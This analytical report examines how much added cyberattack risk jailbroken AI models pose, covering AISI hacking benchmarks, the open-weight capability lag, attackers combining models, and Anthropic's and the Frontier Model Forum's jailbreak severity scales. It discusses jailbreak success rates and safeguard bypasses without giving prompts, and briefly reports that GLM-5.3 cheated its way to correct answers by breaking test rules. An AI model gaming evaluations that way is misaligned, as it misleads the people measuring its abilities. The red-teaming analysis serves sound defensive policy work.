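Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a company's network (the numbers are invented). With existing tools, it has a 10% chance of success. A new model with working safeguards raises this to 12%, because even harmless coding help saves the group some time. If the group has a jailbreak for the new model, the chance rises to 30%. The release adds 2 percentage points, and the jailbreak adds another 18.

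Suppose a second model is already on the market and would give the group a 28% chance. If that model has no safeguards, jailbreaking the new one adds only 2 points. If it has safeguards, and the group has a 50% chance of getting past them, the group's chance without the new model is 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 10% = 19%.

| What else the group can use | Without the new model | New model, safeguards working | New model, jailbroken | Added by the jailbreak |
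|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 10% | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| A second model that needs its own jailbreak | 19% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| A second model without safeguards | 28% | 28% | 30% | 2 points |

The jailbroken model is equally capable in every row, and only the alternatives change. Even 2 percentage points can matter if there are many attackers, since they would mean 20 more break-ins among 1,000 such groups.

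### How close GPT-5.5 came

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to restrict its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which are self-contained problems such as working out what a disguised piece of malware does. Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

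AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The same post lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two, and doesn't explain the change. Ten runs are too few to show firmly which model is better. If two models were equally good and each succeeded about half the time, chance would produce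 a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time.

Anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, while Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Mythos 5 was under export controls at the time.

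So more than one company had already built a closed model with this ability, and in that sense it was shared. Attackers would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, which took AISI's experts six hours.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models matter more to the argument because no company can block a user who runs a downloaded copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that they trail closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

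The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall on a long attack because it plans badly, even when it has the technical skill for the next step.

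Neither comparison reached the level of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump those two had made.

In a joint test, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest US models that month. They tested the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best models finished it in six and seven.

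The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but all of that was credit for partial progress. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

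Anthropic had listed an earlier Kimi model, K2.7, among those that could reproduce Amazon's findings. Kimi models could therefore match what the jailbroken Fable 5 had produced, but a month later they still fell far short of the best closed models on harder work.

### From GLM-5.3 to the Astra models

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's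 safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, because it combined strong hacking ability with weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so independent researchers need to repeat these tests.

GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at every hacking task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it first among open-weight models on a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI, level with where closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both assessments can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other hacking tasks.

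GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. Getting the right answer by breaking a test's rules doesn't show that a model can do the task being tested.

By then, closed models had moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the part of the network that held a company's research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.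 GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, failed every time.

The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons why these results don't prove that the models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

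Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British company networks. He expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
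| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Haigh, citing AISI, December 2026 | Open-weight releases in general | 4–6 |

AISI's two estimates come from similar tests and show the gap narrowing between 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI used a different measure, and Haigh gave only a general range, so their figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed further. All four estimates put the gap at months rather than years. Even if the lag stays the same length, the difference in ability can grow when closed models improve faster, because each month of lag then covers more progress.

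### The case for shared risk

An attacker whom Claude refuses to help can try another company's model or download one. GPT-5.5 was still available after Fable 5 was withdrawn, and nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 because copies of its weights are on machines that Z.ai doesn't control.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies believe governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious actors, and agrees with them. If they are right, defenders gain more from patching their systems than from keeping one product off the market.

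Uren's view was premature, judging by measurements from the following month, in which Kimi K3 completed none of the exploits that the best models completed about half the time. His view looked much more plausible after GLM-5.3 came out.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a different reason to worry less about the most capable models. He argues that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy. Criminals can use a privately run model for many ordinary tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and can direct several AI agents at once. Because no developer can read their conversations or close their account, they may prefer a weaker model they run themselves to a stronger one whose developer keeps records. Jailbreaking the stronger model would then add less risk.

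Human researchers can also already find many of the bugs that models such as Mythos find, according to Axios. Axios also reports that Aisle, a security firm that uses AI, claims its own agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in the comparison, and without published tasks and costs, its claim isn't enough to establish how much of Mythos' ability others could reproduce.

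### Why matching one bug is not enough

To test whether a small model can find a bug that Mythos found, a tester may show it just the faulty code. The small model then only has to recognise the flaw, whereas Mythos may have had to search an entire program for it.

Suppose a program has 10,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. One model flags 10 files and another flags 500, and both sets include the flawed file. If the tester shows each model only that file, both pass. On the whole program, the second model's user has 50 times as many files to check. A fair test therefore has to include harmless code and count false alarms.

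Reliability affects cost as well. At the developers' listed prices, AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a $46 run succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $460 on average. An $85 run that succeeds six times in ten costs about $142 per success, so the model with the higher price is cheaper to use. (These success rates are illustrative, since neither Opus 4.6 nor GLM-5.2 achieved them.)

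Very low prices can reverse this. A $1.19 run would cost less per success than the $85 run if such runs succeeded more than about once in 120 attempts. But repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success, and on a real network each failure may alert the defenders.

Speed can matter even when two models find the same flaw. Defenders try to patch a flaw before anyone exploits it, and Haigh now advises them to do so within hours. So a model that writes a working exploit in an afternoon is more dangerous than one that needs two weeks, although a list of completed tasks would show them as equal.

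The comparison model may also have safeguards. GPT-5.5 could match Mythos Preview on AISI's tasks, but a criminal would probably have needed a jailbreak to get the same help from it. It is circular for two developers to excuse their jailbreaks by pointing to each other's models if both models refuse until jailbroken. Open-weight models are a better basis for the argument. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits in the joint test, and CAISI points out that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

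The most common mistake is to generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while its successors always did. The three models would look identical on a test that included only tasks they could all do. Anthropic's retest of the Amazon findings had the same limitation.

### Attackers who combine models

Most comparisons test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. For example, an attacker might use a cheap open-weight model for most steps and a jailbroken frontier model for only the hardest one.

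Suppose an attack has two stages. An open-weight model completes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so it completes the whole attack 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. A frontier model's safeguards block the first stage, but a narrow jailbreak gets it to complete the second 60% of the time. The frontier model never completes the attack alone, but an attacker who uses the open-weight model for the first stage and the frontier model for the second succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time.

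In this example, a narrow jailbreak adds 45 points of risk, even though a tester who asked the jailbroken model to carry out the whole attack would see it fail every time. When AISI's experts tested Fable 5, they had more success with single questions than with long tasks, and those single answers would be more useful to an attacker who had another model to do the rest.

Combining models can also weaken the case against a particular model. If two open-weight models can together complete both stages, the attacker does not need a frontier model. Marginal risk should therefore be measured by comparing what an attacker can do with the best combination that includes the model and the best combination that excludes it. Testers rarely measure this because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models.

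### Five small steps

A rule that compares each model only with the previous one also lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose a regulator lets a developer release any model that adds less than 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. If that chance starts at 10% and five releases add 4 points each, every release passes, yet the chance triples to 30%. This happens because each release raises the baseline for the next, and nothing in the rule brings it back down.

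Small improvements add up quickly at the current pace. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by 30% in less than two months, and five such increases multiply it by about 3.7 (1.3^5) in about nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin.

The comparison also depends on which models count towards the baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, so a rule that counted Mythos Preview would have treated GPT-5.5 as a small step. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model. If restricted models counted, a developer that restricted a dangerous model would make it easier for a competitor to release a similar one to everybody.

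One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date and judge every later model against it. In the example, the second release would then fail because it brings the total increase to 8 points. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time because it ignores newer tools that attackers already have. A regulator could use both, with the current baseline to assess what withdrawing a single model would achieve and the fixed one to track how far the total risk has risen.

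Developers can reply that they control only their own contribution to the risk. Anthropic can't recall GLM-5.3, and if it withdrew Fable 5 to offset the danger from other companies' models, honest users would lose a useful tool and criminals could still use the other models. It would also be unfair to stop a fifth developer from releasing a model because of what the first four had done.

The reply is sound for one company's choice, but it doesn't address the total risk. If two jailbroken models each give an attacker a 30% chance of success, withdrawing either one changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no marginal risk. Withdrawing both would bring the chance back to 10%, but only someone who can act on both models, such as a government or the companies by agreement, can do that.

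A developer's contribution also includes the time it gives defenders. Anthropic says that the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The ability spread anyway, but attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. If a model will have an unguarded equivalent in five months, its safeguards protect against most of the added risk only until then, and their value depends on what defenders do in that time.

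### Evidence that a risk is new

A jailbroken model poses a new risk if it can complete harmful tasks that no other available model, or combination of models, can complete with similar resources. Testers have to switch off the safeguards of every model they compare. Otherwise, a refusal looks like inability, and a model that refuses more often seems less capable. They then need to include the effort an attacker would need to jailbreak each model, which is close to zero for most open-weight models and may be weeks of expert work for a well-defended closed one.

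The tasks have to be hard enough that some models fail, and the weaker models need a real chance to succeed. AISI says its July setup probably understated what open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Testers also need enough runs. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Bringing that limit down to 3% would take about 100 failures in a row, which would cost about $4,600 at $46 a run.

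Zero Energy is the best evidence so far of a new ability, because the older model failed under the same conditions and the newer ones succeeded every time. But all three models come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether a competitor's model or an open-weight one would also succeed. AISI plans to test other companies' models. If none of them can complete the attack for close to $168, a jailbreak that unlocked GPT-6.2 Astra's full hacking ability would give attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

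## A severity scale for jailbreaks

In the dispute over Fable 5, neither Anthropic nor the US government could cite an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026, after working with its partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale judges a jailbreak mainly by its marginal risk.

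### The four axes

Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes. The table combines the July draft with the outline that Anthropic published on 30 June.

| Axis | What reviewers ask | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
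| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

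Capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak's output helps someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker has to be good at prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a skilled prompter can use may still produce output that is useful to a professional hacker.

Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the three, and that expert judgment is what the model was supposed to replace.

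*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, treats whether someone can automate a technique and package it as a tool as part of ease of weaponization. With such a tool, one skilled person could do the difficult prompting for everyone else.

A jailbreak's discoverability score depends on who knows about it as well as on the technique. A jailbreak that took months to find scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

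### Adding up the scores

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. Addition suits a scale on which risk grows exponentially with each level, because each added point can represent a multiplication of risk. For example, if each point on any axis triples the expected harm, a jailbreak that scores two points higher than another has nine times the expected harm.

Adding the scores works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis, which Anthropic doesn't show. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and a breadth of 0 gets the same total as one with a gain of 1 and a breadth of 3, if their other scores match. The two may not be equally dangerous, since the first gives experts serious help against a single vulnerability, while the second gives slightly better help than existing tools against many.

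Because the scale adds the scores from its four axes, it needs a separate rule for jailbreaks with zero capability gain. Without one, a famous, easy and broad jailbreak that produced only textbook answers would score points on the other three axes and could outrank an obscure one that enabled a real attack. Reviewers therefore stop scoring when the capability gain is zero and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

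Under an older scoring system without such a rule, a jailbreak can get a middling score even if its answers are worthless. 0DIN, which rewards researchers for finding flaws in AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the range of subjects and 30% to the fidelity of the answers. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. With zero fidelity it would still score about 4.5, though 0DIN would presumably reject such a submission.

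The provisional CJS level is also a minimum. Reviewers can raise it if they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in prospect, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
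- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unresolved findings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. A low breadth score alone would hide that danger.

It makes sense to let reviewers raise the level but not lower it. A developer with a product to sell has more reason to argue for a low rating than a high one, and overrating a jailbreak usually does less harm than underrating it. But the rule doesn't stop a developer that wants a low rating from scoring the capability gain at zero in the first step, and then nobody scores the other axes.

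### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell that month, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbreak would then have a high capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

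A rating therefore needs a date, and reviewers may have to revise it when new tools appear. Even when the rating is zero, the flaw can still do harm. An attacker could use Log4Shell to take over a server that was never updated, without needing a jailbreak.

The example leaves open whether reviewers should rate only the reported output or everything the technique could get the model to produce. A current model's training data probably covers Log4Shell, so finding the flaw is weak evidence of its skill. The same jailbreak might get it to search unfamiliar code and find something no scanner detects. A reviewer who looked only at the Log4Shell result would score the gain at zero, but might score it higher after trying the technique on new code.

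### Two scores for the Amazon finding

The rating of Amazon's finding depends on the same choice. Both scorings below are illustrations, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else has issued them as ratings. They assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that totals of 1–4 are low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On more cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
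| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could produce the same results | 1: on harder code, Fable 5 would have given somewhat more help than other models |
| Breadth | Scoring stops | 2: the technique found several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Scoring stops | 3: it took little skill in prompting |
| Discoverability | Scoring stops | 3: other people could soon have found it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Total of 9, CJS-3 (high) |

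The left-hand column follows from Anthropic's retest and its June statement that the reported jailbreaks gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak minor "at most", but admits to knowing very little about the specifics.

The think tank CNAS (2026) was less sure, writing on 26 June that the severity "remains contested" and that researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. It also mentioned reports that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. If those reports are right, jailbreaks of the model weren't hard to find, which supports a high score for discoverability.

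According to Axios, Anthropic officials told the administration that the alleged jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same result. On this scale, the availability of the same result from other models lowers the capability gain, but simplicity raises ease of weaponization and probably discoverability. If the capability gain is above zero, the simplicity argument would therefore count against Anthropic, because it makes the jailbreak more serious.

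In this illustration, one point of capability gain moves the finding from the lowest level to the second highest, because the eight points from the other axes then count toward the total. The size of the jump depends on the assumed bands, but a scale that adds the other scores only when capability gain is above zero will tend to produce one. If reviewers instead accepted that trusted researchers had kept the technique confidential, discoverability would fall to zero and the total to 6, a medium rating.

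The scale would therefore not have settled the June dispute, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test the same technique on harder targets and have other models attempt those targets for comparison.

### How software flaws differ from jailbreaks

Software companies have rated the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. Anthropic cites it as a precedent, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The basic CVSS score reflects how an attacker can reach a flaw, what access the attack requires and how much damage it can do to the affected system. CJS starts by comparing what an attacker can do with a jailbreak to what they could do without it. The basic CVSS score doesn't include that kind of comparison, so it doesn't fall when attackers get better tools.

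Software flaws are also easier to define than jailbreaks. A flaw is in particular code in particular versions of a program, so the vendor can change the code and a tester can check that the flaw is gone. People may disagree about whether a reworded jailbreak prompt is a new technique or the old one, and the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Reviewers have to decide which variations count as the same technique before they can score breadth.

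Fixing a jailbreak is harder for similar reasons. A developer can retrain a classifier to recognise a reported technique, but the classifier may miss some variations and block legitimate work, as Fable 5's new classifier did. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Like the proofs about filters, this proof doesn't rule out a partial fix.

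Resilient Cyber bases its main warning on the history of CVSS. US federal agencies long used CVSS to set repair deadlines, although it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The article cites research in which prioritizing flaws by CVSS severity did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that considers more context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

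The CJS axes also don't measure whether attackers are using the jailbreak. Yet Anthropic's June example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use against critical power grids or banking systems, and the company promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for that class as soon as it confirmed the severity. Active use is a good reason for urgency, but it raises the rating only at reviewers' discretion. This matters in practice, since Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

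Resilient Cyber also wants the rating to reflect what the jailbroken model can reach. A customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than an agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, which would judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone. This objection is strongest for prompt injection, where an outsider turns a company's AI system against it. When the user is the attacker and the target is someone else's network, the user chooses which tools to connect, so where the model was originally deployed matters less.

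### Who sets the baseline and who grades

Log4Shell is an easy case because nobody disputes that scanners can find it. In other cases, reviewers must decide what counts as "widely available", because a comparable model may have its own safeguards, be limited to partners or need expensive hardware. Two reviewers could reasonably choose different baselines and disagree about whether a jailbreak scores zero.

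The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called this problem, the "baselining challenge", an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. A dated list of reference tools and models, with a stated number of attempts for each, would help. Reviewers could still argue about the list, but they would do so before they knew which developer's jailbreak would be rated less severe because of it.

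Critics also object to developers grading their own products. Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber says a scale owned by AI companies would raise the same doubts about credibility as software vendors scoring their own flaws, though it notes that some vendors do this. It would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a software-security organisation whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System has reached version 0.8. A founding member of that project wrote the article and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented there, so a move to OWASP would reduce the developers' control without excluding them.

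Developers do have a good reason to take part in the grading, because they can run the model without its safeguards and measure how much of its ability a jailbreak unlocked, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft rubric, but that won't show whether a particular jailbreak was scored correctly. To check that, someone outside the company would need to repeat the comparison behind the capability-gain score, especially when the company has set that score at zero.

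### Why the scale doesn't fit biology

On the cyber scale, the highest capability-gain scores go to jailbreaks that help experts as well as novices. In biology, developers worry more about help for novices. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that a model crosses a critical threshold when it gives non-experts substantial help, such as specialised knowledge and troubleshooting. A jailbreak that brought a beginner up to the level of a trained biologist might score low on the cyber scale because it wouldn't help someone who already had that training.

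Scoring ease of weaponization would also mislead, because a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work, while a hacking tool can run as soon as the model has written it. Almost every biological jailbreak would score lower for that reason, even one that removed the hardest obstacle. Scoring breadth would mislead in a similar way, since help with a single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe.

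Anthropic offers the scale only for cyber jailbreaks, so these objections apply only to extending it to other domains. In its separate bounty for constitutional classifiers, Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. That criterion works better for weapons questions, where a vague answer gives a novice little help, but it doesn't account for what the novice could have learned elsewhere.

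### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Along with the draft, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. El lado del mal described this as a change in how seriously companies took jailbreaks, and noted that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved.

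| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's Version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest capability-gain score | 4: expert-level output, or major help to experts | 3: about as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
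| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The ceiling could correct the jump in the Amazon illustration. If a low capability gain caps the final rating, a simple, well-known jailbreak that adds only slightly to existing tools can't reach a high level just by scoring high on the other axes.

The forum also states more explicitly that the baseline includes the black market. A jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic adds little, because criminals can already buy that service. It would score higher if the attack were better than anything on sale.

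Some of the new definitions raise problems. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works across two entirely unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign, so it could get that score even if it fails in most other categories. A jailbreak gets the lowest score for discovery if it requires very expensive computing, special infrastructure or privileged access. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 might score low for discovery because its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, even though nobody knows how much longer an outsider would have needed.

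The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, backs the project as a member of the forum, but membership doesn't commit a company to publishing scores. Members could already share scores privately under a March 2025 agreement, described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks.

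Anthropic's public statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 matches the wording of the scale's top level, but without scores for the individual axes, outsiders can't tell how close any known jailbreak came to that level.

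## Rules that set the bar by comparison

A severity scale rates a jailbreak after someone finds it, but a rule for releasing models must specify in advance how much resistance is enough. Since no developer can promise that a model has no jailbreak, most rules compare the model with something else. The European Union's code of practice, the US arrangements of 2026 and the leading developers' own policies all use some form of comparison, but none of them sets a level of jailbreak resistance that a tester could measure.

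### Four things to compare a model with

| Reference point | What testers must measure | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of peer models | Results of the same attacks on every model, with the same settings and dates | Choose weak peers, or train against the published attacks |
| Capability available elsewhere | What an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and with the best alternative | Test on tasks so easy that both succeed |
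| The developer's previous model | Results of the same attacks on both versions, domain by domain | Start from a weak model, or let gains in one domain hide losses in another |
| Effort an attacker needs | Expert hours or money spent to reach a stated result, with stated access | Hire less skilled testers, or give them less time and information |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that companies usually describe their safeguards by comparing a model with the version before it, which shows that the safeguards improved but not that they are secure. Anthropic went further in June 2026, saying tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective" than those of any previously deployed model. AISI, one of the testers, had warned that its testing hours didn't support such a comparison.

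When a rule compares a model with its peers, the bar depends on which peers count. Suppose five models take an expert 2, 5, 8, 60 and 100 hours to jailbreak. If the rule requires the median, a model that lasts one working day passes, and the three weakest developers can keep the bar there by not improving. If it requires the best result, four of the five models fail. A compromise is to require every model to withstand any attack that at least two competitors already withstand, so that no single company sets the bar and a weak majority can't keep it low.

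A developer can also affect what is available elsewhere. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones. If either released an open-weight model that was good at hacking, a jailbreak of its closed model would add less risk, and the company could cite its own release as the reason.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on the attackers' tools, though not on any other model. A jailbreak that takes 50 hours this year may take five next year, even if the model doesn't change.

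### Four verdicts on Grok

Timm and colleagues report that FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later, both at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows how Grok 4.5 measures up against each reference point. The $10,000 limit is hypothetical.

| Grok 4.5 compared with | Biology | The other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Better: ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell to none | About the same or worse |
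| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Level: none found for any of the three | Much worse |
| Capability available elsewhere | Unknown | Unknown |
| A minimum cost of $10,000 per universal jailbreak | Pass, if FAR.AI's lower bound is right | Fail |

Grok 4.5 eliminated every universal biology jailbreak the expert had found in its predecessor, but it was far easier than the best models to jailbreak for help with chemical weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. SpaceXAI could truthfully cite the first result and a competitor the second. A regulator who looked only at biology would pass Grok 4.5 by three of the four reference points, but it would probably fail a rule that no domain may get worse, even when compared with its predecessor.

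The third row is empty because FAR.AI tested whether the models gave detailed harmful answers, not whether attackers could get equally good answers elsewhere. If a downloadable model supplied the same help, the hundreds of jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 would add little risk, and Grok 4.5 would pass with its safeguards unchanged. The pass on effort in biology is weakly supported because the software graders often missed real biology jailbreaks.

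### "Similarly safe or safer" in the European code

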